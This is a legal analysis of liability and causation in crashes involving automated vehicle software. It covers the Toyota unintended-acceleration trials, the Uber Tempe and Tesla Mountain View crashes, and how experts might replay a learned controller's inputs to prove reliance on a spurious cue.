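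In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Koopman told the jury that the throttle system had a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure could make the whole system unsafe, and that every car of the model shared this defect. He also described a safer design, in which two independent computers each read the pedal and compare results. They carry on if the readings are close, such as 15 and 16 degrees, but shut the system down if they are far apart, such as 16 and 30. He said that the rail, aviation and chemical industries already worked this way.

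In his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr showed the jury how a software failure could cause unintended acceleration. He explained that Task X both set the throttle and ran the safety modes meant to respond to faults, so one failure could disable both. When testers killed the task in a real Camry, the car passed 90 miles per hour and no safety mode acted for 30 seconds. If the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task died, the acceleration ended only after the driver lifted it completely, which few people would do in a car accelerating out of control.

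Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific software defects with complete certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence. He still concluded that the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause, and "more likely than not" is the ordinary civil standard of proof. He reasoned largely by elimination. The car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed, a witness said the driver was braking, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault.

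Selna had refused to let him take this step in California. The facts suited it better in Oklahoma, since a frozen throttle can explain why a moving car would not slow down. The Oklahoma case also had a different judge, Patricia Parrish, who had denied Toyota's motion concerning Barr in September, according to a press report that Cole Legal Group (2013) reposted.

Barr also proposed a safer design, in which a second chip would reset the engine computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already received the necessary signals and had room for the extra instructions, so he estimated the added cost per car at zero. A claimant who sues over a learned controller will rarely have such a simple and inexpensive alternative to propose.

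According to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form*, the jury found for Bookout on product liability and for Toyota on a separate claim of deceit. The jury also found that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights, which made punitive damages possible, but Toyota settled before the jury could set them. Barr (2013), in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, puts the ordinary damages at $1.5 million for each victim and describes the verdict as a decision that software defects directly caused the crash.

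The verdict form in *Bookout* required jurors to state which side won the product liability claim, but not which defect they had found or whether it was in the software. One of Bookout's lawyers thought the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, which Toyota "just couldn't explain." In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, an exchange among safety engineers, one participant wrote that the evidence had shown plausible ways for the software to cause acceleration but nothing directly linking them to this crash. Another agreed, but said it depends on what counts as a direct link. *Bookout* shows that a claimant can win before a jury on such evidence, but it created no rule that other courts must follow.

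### The 2026 touchscreen ruling

Neither case means a claimant can simply describe a malfunction and wait for the maker to explain it. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Defeats Suit Alleging Frozen Touch Screen Caused Accident* (2026) reports that Judge Nelson Román of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York granted Tesla summary judgment against Robyn Wilson-Wolf on 12 January 2026. She had crashed a 2021 Model 3 in March 2022 and blamed its touchscreen, which she said had frozen and gone black.

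Wilson-Wolf had no expert witness. The trade publication Insurance Journal quotes the judge's view that questions about software, safety systems and their effect on a moving car are "beyond the understanding of an ordinary juror." Wilson-Wolf also offered no evidence of a safer design and none that could rule out other causes. The road was snowy and icy, and police blamed unsafe speed and an unsafe lane change in their report.

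In *St. John*, the experts had not found the fault either, but they had examined the code, explained how it might fail and proposed safer designs, which gave the jury something to combine with St. John's testimony. Her account also pointed towards a defect, because a car that accelerates while the driver brakes has malfunctioned. Wilson-Wolf described a car sliding on ice, which the ice alone probably explains, and accepted that the steering, brakes and accelerator remained available.

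Tesla also had data, and its representative found no sign of a frozen screen in the car's diagnostic records. Wilson-Wolf replied that the records do not capture every malfunction, and that resets before the crash might have erased some data. She could have been right, but she would have needed an expert to show it. Selna's remark that a clean record would have helped Toyota suggests that better logging will often help makers, at least when the log is designed to record the kind of failure the claimant alleges.

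The law is less settled when the log is missing. In a case before the Kings County Supreme Court (2026), a New York trial court, Tesla argued that the claimant could not offer any data-driven evidence that a system had failed, because fire had damaged the car's event recorder. Under the reasoning of the Georgia tyre case, a claimant should not lose merely because the accident destroyed the proof.

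### What an expert must do even with full access

A learned controller may have no faulty line of code to find. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) used three invented accidents to examine what an expert would still have to prove if the defendant handed over its documents, training data and logs. Most of the researchers worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

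In the first example, a robot that cleans streets hits a baby's stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. An expert would check whether the stroller appears in the robot's list of detected objects, then examine the raw sensor data for signs that someone had jammed or deceived the sensors. If the sensors worked and the stroller is missing from the list, the expert can connect that omission with the decision to drive on. But the stroller may have had no brake on and rolled into the robot. Even if the robot did miss it, the reason might be a software update that raised the threshold for counting something as an obstacle, an update the operator never installed, or stickers vandals had put on the banner, and each of these would point to a different defendant.

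The second accident involves a delivery drone that lands on a child who has run towards it. If the drone did detect the child, the expert has to reconstruct the wind, rotor speeds, planned route and control commands to see why it did not abort the landing. Some drones might leave no such record, because a single network could turn raw sensor data directly into rotor commands without producing a readable list of obstacles. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think it may then be impossible to establish a clear causal link.

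In the third case, a school robot that adapts to the children it works with strikes one of them. The expert would have to separate how the robot behaved when sold from what it learned afterwards, and a court might doubt that the maker could have foreseen the change. The researchers expect safety rules to forbid learning after sale wherever it could make a robot dangerous, so this difficulty may be less common than the other two.

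They conclude that lawmakers should ease the burden of proof on victims, and the EU's 2024 Directive does so with presumptions of defect and cause. Their cases reasonably support this conclusion, though they chose them to bring out the difficulties. They are probably too pessimistic about the drone. An expert who cannot read a network's intermediate steps can still run it again with a different input. They come close to this point when they note that a maker might show that the same robot would have behaved correctly in slightly different light. A claimant could use the same result to argue that the robot depended on the light.

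### Replaying the crash with the cue altered

A crash involving a learned controller is in one respect easier to investigate than a Toyota crash, if the vehicle stored its inputs. Barr could not recreate the state of Bookout's engine computer, but an expert can feed a van's stored camera images and other inputs back into the same version of the software. If the network carries information forward from one moment to the next, as some do, the expert also has to restore that internal state or start the replay well before the crash.

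An expert could test the van that braked for a child only when its own dashboard brake light was on. In this example, which uses invented figures, the expert replays the recording 1,000 times with the light off, as it was in the crash, and the van brakes in 40 replays. The expert then edits the images so that the light appears to be on, changes nothing else, and runs another 1,000 replays. The van brakes in 970 of them. The replays in each set differ slightly in brightness, sensor noise and timing, because a network can react to tiny changes and a single result could be a fluke.

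The van brakes in 97 percent of replays with the light on and 4 percent with it off, which is strong evidence that the network relies on the light. The maker's best reply would be that the network reacted to the editing rather than the light. The expert can test this by editing the replays to light a different dashboard lamp of the same size. If the van still hardly ever brakes, the editing does not explain the braking.

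Researchers already use this kind of test. Yang, Huang and colleagues erased pedestrians from street images to see whether driving policies changed their plans, and Cercola and colleagues removed the speed record from Alpamayo-1.5. Such published methods should help an expert satisfy *Daubert*. But an expert who can test a theory is also obliged to do so. Selna excused Koopman from testing because he could not realistically have done it, but excluded evidence of the full-throttle bug because someone could have tested it. An expert who has the log and the network but offers only a theory about the brake light may well be excluded, as Muckenhirn was.

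### Reliance on the cue is not yet the cause of the injury

The 970 replays show how the defective controller would have acted if the light had been on before anything applied the brakes, which could not have happened on the road. They do not show that a sound van would have stopped in 97 percent of cases. Whether the shortcut was a but-for cause of the injury is a separate question, which depends on whether the child would have escaped if the van had had the safer design.

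To answer that, the expert needs the alternative controller, for instance one trained on recordings in which the brake light came on at random. That controller has to brake early enough for the van to stop before it reaches the child. Suppose the van is travelling at 10 metres per second, the child is 20 metres ahead and the brakes slow the van by 5 metres per second every second. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 100 ÷ 10, or 10 metres. That leaves 10 metres, which the van covers in one second, so the controller has one second to react.

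The recording alone cannot show whether the safer design would have saved the child. Once the alternative van slows down, its cameras would see something different from what the original van recorded, so a simulator has to supply the rest. If the alternative van stops in time in 620 of 1,000 simulated runs, the child has shown that the safer design would more likely than not have saved her. She has not shown this if it stops in only 450, although the evidence that the original van relied on the brake light is equally strong in both cases.

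She might still argue that a slower impact would have hurt her less. If the alternative controller took one and a half seconds to react, the van would hit her at about 7 metres per second instead of 10. A doctor would then have to say how much of the injury the extra speed caused.

A percentage of simulated runs is a probability only if the runs vary what is really uncertain about the crash, such as the grip of the road or the child's exact position. An expert who simulates a wet road half the time, when witnesses agree that it was dry, can push the figure below 50 percent while describing the software accurately. The figure can also depend on which alternative network the expert simulates, because training the same design twice can produce two networks that act differently. A careful expert would therefore train several and report the results for all of them.

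The child could also win without proving that the controller relied on the dashboard lamp. If lighting the lamp changed nothing, but the alternative controller still stopped in 62 percent of the runs, her lawyers would have misidentified the fault but might still have a good design claim. They could also ask the court to infer a defect from the malfunction, since a van with working brakes and clean cameras that drives into a child in plain view is much like the Restatement's steering example. Mark Geistfeld's worry that almost any crash by an AI could count as a malfunction is strongest in a case like this. The inference would be harder with a driver on board, because the maker could blame the driver alone, as Tesla did in *Benavides*.

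### Logs, weights and later versions

All of this depends on the claimant getting access to the material. Barr and his team spent about 18 months with Toyota's code in a secure room in Maryland, under confidentiality agreements. Safety Research & Strategies reports that guards let no paper in or out. Few people with an ordinary injury could pay for such a review. Barr's work served many claimants at once, and Toyota later settled more than 250 injury and death claims, according to a claimants' lawyer quoted in Safety Research & Strategies' *UK Tire Age Bills Moves Forward*.

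For a learned controller, the expert would need more than source code. The replay requires the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training, the code that prepares the camera pictures, and the exact version of the controller that was running in the crash. Retraining an alternative also requires the training data. Frank Ramos, a defence lawyer writing for the insurance and litigation association CLM, tells makers to expect demands for training data, model architecture, test procedures and internal messages about known limitations.

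A maker that updates its vans every few weeks may have replaced the relevant network before the child's family finds a lawyer, so the lawyer should immediately ask the maker to preserve the old version. Testing the current version proves little about the old one. If the new version stops for the child, that suggests a safer design was possible, but federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective. They may admit the fix as evidence that a safer design was feasible if the maker disputes that.

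### What explanation methods can prove

Ramos illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car that runs a red light. Its engineers can reconstruct what the system did but cannot say why. Explanation methods are meant to show why, and by 2026 some could help a claimant, but none could replace the replays.

A heatmap that highlights the dashboard may suggest to an expert which part of the picture to alter first, but it does not show that the van would have braked had the dashboard looked different. In the 2026 chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, heatmaps added almost nothing to the detection of errors, which is a reason to be careful with them in court. A network's internal data can also mislead, in the maker's favor. Cercola and colleagues could tell from Alpamayo-1.5's internal image data whether an obstacle was present, yet the model often failed to brake. A maker that proves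 the child's presence could be read from its network's internal data has therefore not proved that the network used that information.

Some claimants now argue that a system is defective simply because nobody can explain it. Ramos takes this argument seriously and says that such a claimant need not prove that the particular decision was wrong. That seems doubtful as a matter of causation, because a van that recorded its reasons perfectly could still have hit the child. The missing explanation would be a but-for cause only if having it would have changed the outcome, for example by prompting an engineer to find the shortcut before the van went on sale, or by triggering an emergency stop when the controller was unsure.

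## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018: the developer and the safety operator

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 kept records detailed enough for investigators to trace what its software did to within a fraction of a second. Toyota's engine software, by contrast, kept no record of its own failures. But it remained unclear who was responsible for Herzberg's death. Uber had put an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes, and she was looking down shortly before the crash.

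Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. It was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, just under the speed limit.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label came from radar and the others from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

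| Seconds before impact | What the software labeled her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
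| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary.

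Whenever the software changed its label for Herzberg, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. Her successive positions formed a line leading into the car's lane, but the software kept starting again from a single position, which couldn't show the direction she was moving. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to record several positions, it predicted the wrong path because it assumed she would follow the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as stationary and planned to steer to her right. She was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later that plan was no longer possible.

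The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, though that label would have been only a partial help. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their measured speed and direction to predict a crossing if it labeled them as pedestrians continuously.

### Learned parts and written rules

The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms. The component that labeled objects was probably a trained network, as was common by 2018. The rules for assigning goals and discarding old positions look like choices that engineers wrote into the software.

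The crosswalk assumption is therefore probably an engineered proxy, with a nearby crosswalk standing in for a person's intention to cross. However, in one sentence of its report, the NTSB attributes the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian partly to the absence of a crosswalk. That would be a true shortcut if a trained network had learned to recognise pedestrians partly by their location. Elsewhere in the report, though, the NTSB says that the system could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk. An expert could have tested the two explanations by replaying the sensor data with a crosswalk added to the scene.

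A proxy is easier to challenge in court than a learned shortcut, because the claimant does not first have to show what a network learned. Uber could hardly have called a crossing like Herzberg's unforeseeable. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such crossings, but its software did not treat crossing there as a pedestrian's likely goal.

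### The braking delay and the disabled Volvo system

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. This delay, which Uber called "action suppression," gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the software sounded no alert when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

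After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 miles per hour.

Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, under that limit, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 miles per hour. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 miles per hour. The braking rules may therefore have made the difference between injury and death,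 though a medical expert would need to assess that. The failure to predict the pedestrian's path came earlier and mattered more.

The Volvo had its own system for warning drivers and braking for pedestrians, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

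Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. A defence expert would also point out that Volvo designed its pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 miles per hour, slightly below the car's speed when the simulated braking began. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course at the correct speed, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

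That is unusually good evidence of a safer design. The child's lawyers in the delivery-van example would have to train a new controller to show what it would have done, but here the alternative was already in the car. Uber later changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking command takes priority, and kept the Volvo system on during tests.

Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. In the simulation, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Several things had changed at once, so the simulation does not show which change would have saved her.

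Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so her family's lawyers would have needed the logs and their own experts to prove much of what the NTSB had found.

### The settlement and the criminal case

Herzberg's family settled with Uber and never had to prove their case against the company. On 29 March, eleven days after the crash, Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* that the matter had been "resolved" on undisclosed terms. WLRN (2018) reported that the agreement was with Herzberg's husband and daughter, and Courthouse News found no indication that her relatives had sued before settling.

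The criminal case took five years. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a letter dated 4 March, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no reasons, and recommended expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

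The case then returned to the local office, and in August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

None of this settled who was liable in tort. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and negligent homicide requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. A civil claimant needs to show only that ordinary carelessness was more likely than not. Polk's decision not to charge Uber therefore left open whether the company had been negligent. The operator's plea to endangerment did not establish that the operator caused Herzberg's death, because the offense requires only recklessly exposing someone to a serious risk.

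Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, also argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the grand jury should have compared her with someone monitoring an automated car, not with an ordinary driver. That seems right in principle, since the jobs are different, but it does not necessarily help her, because watching the road was the main part of her job.

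### Does a distracted operator break the chain of causation?

Uber's best argument against a civil claim would have been that Vasquez's conduct was a superseding cause, a later act so unexpected that the law stops holding the earlier wrongdoer responsible for what follows. A careless later act usually does not qualify if it was foreseeable, especially if the earlier conduct was dangerous because such an act might follow.

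The evidence against Vasquez was strong. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On her first pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Kratter and Morrison deny that she was watching the show.

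The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Kratter and Morrison reply that her conduct "barely cracked" the agency's top ten concerns, because it appears ninth in the list of findings. That is a poor argument, because the list follows the order of the report and begins with things that played no part in the crash.

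Their stronger point is that Uber should have expected inattention. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, an effect known as automation complacency. The NTSB describes humans as very poor at this kind of monitoring, and the problem gets worse as the machine improves. Vasquez's car had signaled her to take over only once in 39 minutes.

Uber also had evidence from its own staff. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) describes an operator in Pittsburgh who took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car. When managers showed him the video, he saw himself typing on his phone as the car drove on, which he did not remember doing. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine and fired the other nine. More operators probably broke the rule, because managers seldom checked the videos.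 Vasquez's supervisor said he had never reviewed hers.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, who had to look away from the road to record events on a tablet. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019). Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers to urge them to bring back the second operator. Uber told Wired that cost had not been a factor in the change to one operator.

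A court would therefore probably have found Vasquez's inattention foreseeable. Uber could still argue that it expected brief lapses, not an operator watching a television show. The NTSB's report supports both sides, since it calls her 26.5-second glance deliberate but also describes her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. But Uber only had to foresee that operators would look at their phones instead of the road, and it had already fired people for that.

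### Why Uber would answer for her negligence anyway

Even a court that blamed Vasquez alone would probably have made Uber pay. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and trained them. Vasquez was on shift, in Uber's car, on a route Uber had assigned. Breaking a company rule does not usually take an employee outside the course of employment, since otherwise employers could escape liability by forbidding carelessness.

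Suppose a jury had valued the family's loss at $10 million and assigned 25 percent of the fault to Herzberg, 45 percent to Vasquez and 30 percent to Uber for its own decisions. Arizona law reduces damages by the victim's share, which leaves $7.5 million. Uber would owe all of it, because it is liable for Vasquez's share as well as its own. Shifting fault between Vasquez and Uber would not change the amount Uber owes the family.

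If Vasquez had not been Uber's employee or agent, Uber would ordinarily have owed only $3 million in this example, and the family would have had to seek the other $4.5 million from her. The amount a developer owes can therefore depend heavily on whether the person behind the wheel works for the developer or owns the car, as the driver did in Tesla's Mountain View crash.

Uber's own negligence would still have mattered for punitive damages, which usually depend on how badly the company itself behaved. It would also have mattered if the jury had found that Vasquez acted reasonably for someone in her position, because an employer is not vicariously liable for an employee who was not negligent.

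Strict product liability would have been harder to apply to Uber, because it normally covers products that a business sells or otherwise supplies, and Uber was testing its own prototype. The claim against Uber would have rested mainly on negligence, with the safer designs as evidence of carelessness. Volvo did sell the car and could have argued that Uber had altered it, but Volvo had helped make it possible to switch off the safety system.

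### The case for the operator as the intended safeguard

Uber's basic arrangement was arguably reasonable. Any driving system makes mistakes during development, and Uber openly relied on a person to catch them. An earlier NTSB document records Uber's position that the system "relies on an attentive operator to intervene." Operators had at least three weeks of training, including practice with pedestrians on a closed course. Uber told them to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, banned phones, and paid roughly $20 to $24 an hour. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. If every foreseeable lapse by a trained supervisor made the design negligent, developers could hardly test on public roads.

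A trial judge's reasoning in another Arizona case, *Maywald v. Toyota*, gives this view some support. According to the law firm Bowman and Brooke, a driver fell asleep in a 2019 Toyota 4Runner and hit a van, whose occupants argued that the car should have had a lane-departure warning. The judge found no defect, reasoning that the driver, not the car, is responsible for staying in the lane. But that driver was steering, while in Tempe Uber's software was driving and Uber's system had switched off a safeguard that the car already had.

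The argument is a better defence of the software than of Uber as a whole. Rough software can be acceptable in a test if the supervision is good, but Uber was also responsible for the supervision. After the crash, Uber took two measures that did not require a better driving network. It put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

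### The claims against Tempe and Arizona

On the first anniversary of the crash, Herzberg's husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe and the state for wrongful death, KTAR reported. They had earlier made a $10 million claim against the city, arguing that a paved median had encouraged her to cross there, according to Digital Trends' *Arizona city slammed with $10M lawsuit over fatal Uber autonomous car accident*. The brick paving looked like a path, despite four signs against crossing. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

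The city had a possible defence in an Arizona statute, quoted in a case summary from Arizona Courts. The statute protects public bodies from liability for a road design that met accepted engineering standards when they prepared it, provided they give reasonably adequate warning of unreasonably dangerous hazards. The signs would have helped the city show that it had given adequate warning.

The case against the state had some support from the NTSB, which listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor in the crash. But failing to regulate a company is a less direct cause of injury than building a misleading path. Before the crash, the governor's chief of staff told Phoenix New Times that the state would probably not be liable if a self-driving car killed someone.

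The claims against Tempe could have brought Uber's conduct before a jury even though Uber had settled. Arizona generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, and lets a jury assign fault to someone who has already settled. Tempe would therefore have had a strong incentive to prove that Uber was mostly to blame.

### What the settlement left undecided

Kratter and Morrison suggest that Uber settled quickly to keep damaging documents out of a civil suit. That may be true, but Uber also had an ordinary reason to settle if it expected to be held liable for its employee's negligence.

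Because Uber settled with Herzberg's family, no court ruled in a suit by the family against Uber on whether the crosswalk assumption was negligent, or whether a developer may rely on one person to watch a system that seldom needs help. No jury in such a suit weighed Herzberg's own conduct, which the NTSB found had broken Arizona's pedestrian laws and may have reflected impairment by methamphetamine. The settlement also left open whether a trained network's unstable labels would count as a defect in a car that a company had sold.

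## Tesla's Mountain View crash, 2018: the injured driver, the supplier and the road authority

Uber would probably have had to pay for the carelessness of the person meant to watch its test car, because it employed her. Tesla, by contrast, sells its cars to the people who have to watch them. Walter Huang, who died at Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, was a Tesla customer who failed to react while supervising his car.

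Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving to work on US Highway 101 in a 2017 Model X with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise both. A lane to Huang's left led off to State Route 85. A paved wedge called a gore separated that lane from his. It had white lines along its sides and a concrete barrier at its far end. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* reports that the car moved left into the gore and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 miles per hour. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier.

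### The last six seconds

The car's data, as reported in *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020), showed that shortly before the crash the Tesla was travelling below the 75 miles per hour Huang had set, about 83 feet behind another vehicle. Autosteer began to turn left 5.9 seconds before impact. About a second later, it lost the lane lines it had been tracking and began to follow lines that led into the gore.

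At 3.9 seconds before impact, the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead, and the car began to speed up from 62 miles per hour. By 3.5 seconds it was almost centred in the gore, following the wide white lines on either side as if they marked a lane. The car gave no collision warning, its automatic emergency braking did not activate, and Huang did not brake or steer.

### Did the car rely on a spurious cue?

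Two clear lines with open road between them nearly always mark a lane, but in a gore they mark an area where nobody should drive. If Tesla's software had learned from its training data to treat any such pair of lines as a lane, it was relying on a shortcut.

Nobody has shown that the system relied on a spurious cue. Wagman reports that NTSB staff said they could not pinpoint why the car steered left, but thought the likely cause was a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunshine affecting the cameras and the vehicle ahead. If so, the car failed to see the right lines and then followed the only ones it could see. Tesla later updated the software to recognise faded markings better, which is consistent with this explanation. The timing fits less well, because the car began to turn about a second before it lost the lane lines, though the published times are approximate.

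Human drivers also hit this barrier. Vehicles struck its cushion at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, according to the NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019). The markings may have misled those drivers too, or some may have changed their minds about the exit too late.

If Tesla had the camera images, an expert could have replayed the car's approach twice, once with the faded lines repainted and once with the gore lines erased. Without such a test, reliance on a spurious cue is only a plausible explanation.

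A trained network probably found the lines, but the acceleration looks like the result of a rule that engineers wrote. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report on an earlier Autopilot crash at Williston, Florida, describes the cruise control as returning to its set speed once the area ahead is no longer obstructed. At Mountain View, the system evidently used the absence of a detected vehicle as a proxy for an open road. Because of this engineered proxy, the car was moving faster when the steering error led to the crash.

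### Huang's phone and his earlier trips

Huang had reason to distrust Autopilot at this spot. ABC7 News reports that the car had steered towards it several times before and that he had had to take over. His family said he had complained about it. GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* reports that on 27 February Autosteer turned the steering wheel six degrees towards the gore, and a correction followed two seconds later. The system had detected his hands on the wheel that time.

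These incidents help both sides. They suggest that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash, and that Huang knew he needed to pay attention. But they show a fault that recurred at a known place, which is far better evidence than the Toyota claimants had. The Model S in the Williston crash periodically sent its stored data to Tesla. If Huang's car did the same, Tesla may have had records of the earlier swerves before he died.

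A game was open on the driver's phone on the day of the crash, and the NTSB concluded that it had likely distracted him. Just before the trial was due to start, Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla said he was playing Sega's *Total War: Three Kingdoms* at the time, and that his family's lawyers replied that an open app did not prove it. The car detected no hands on the wheel from the moment it turned left until the impact, which is consistent with distraction.

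### A careless driver with a defective car

A driver can be careless and still have a claim against the maker of a defective car. Most American states apply comparative fault, but they differ in how they treat a driver who bears most of the blame. The table shows what a claimant would receive for a loss of $10 million.

| Driver's share of fault | States with no cut-off, such as California | States that bar a claimant more than half at fault | States that bar any careless claimant |
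|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $6m | $6m | Nothing |
| 60 percent | $4m | Nothing | Nothing |

Only a handful of states still bar plaintiffs who were partly at fault from recovering anything, and they apply that rule mainly to negligence claims. California extended comparative fault to strict product liability in 1978, so Tesla could have used Huang's conduct to reduce the damages under either negligence or strict liability.

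A driver who was looking at a phone should expect a large reduction in damages. In *Benavides*, where the victim was a bystander, the jury put 67 percent of the fault on the distracted driver and 33 percent on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). If that driver had sued, the same split would have allowed him to recover a third of his losses in California and nothing in a state that bars recovery by plaintiffs more than half at fault.

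Tesla also won two jury trials against injured users in 2023. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that jurors in one trial blamed the driver's distraction because Tesla had warned about the system. The other jury considered only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, so its verdict is weak evidence on whether Autopilot's design was safe.

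### Foreseeable misuse

Tesla could also argue that the car was not defective and that Huang had misused it. This argument fails if the misuse was foreseeable, because a maker has to design for predictable misuse. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Special Verdict Form* (2024), drawn up for the jury in the Huang case, asked whether the Model X was as safe as an ordinary consumer would have expected "when used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way." A driver's foreseeable inattention can still reduce the damages, but it does not release the maker from liability for a defective design.

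Inattention was foreseeable by the time Huang bought his car in late 2017. In the Williston crash the year before, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the driver's last trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It used force on the steering wheel as a proxy for attention, and the weight of a hand could be enough. Above 45 miles per hour, that car allowed one to five minutes without hands on the wheel before its first warning. Weeks before Huang's purchase, the NTSB published its finding that this design had let the driver disengage for long periods. It reached much the same conclusion about Mountain View, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, criticised a "lack of system safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuses of technology," as The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020) reports.

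A better monitoring system might not have saved Huang. After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before hands-off warnings, but at 90 miles per hour the first visual alert still came only after 10 seconds, and Huang's hands may not have been off the wheel for that long. In a more relevant change, Tesla made the car alert drivers earlier if their hands were off the wheel and it detected an unusual lane line, or found neither a valid line nor a vehicle ahead. Huang's family would have needed an expert to show that such an alert would have come early enough for him to look up and steer away.

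### What difference it makes that he knew

Tesla pleaded assumption of risk, which once barred claims by people who had knowingly chosen to face a danger. In California and many other states, unreasonably choosing to face a known danger now usually counts as comparative fault, which reduces the damages. Huang knew of a place where Autopilot had repeatedly steered wrongly, and turning it on near there and then looking away is worse than ordinary inattention. His knowledge would therefore probably have increased his share of the fault without ending the claim.

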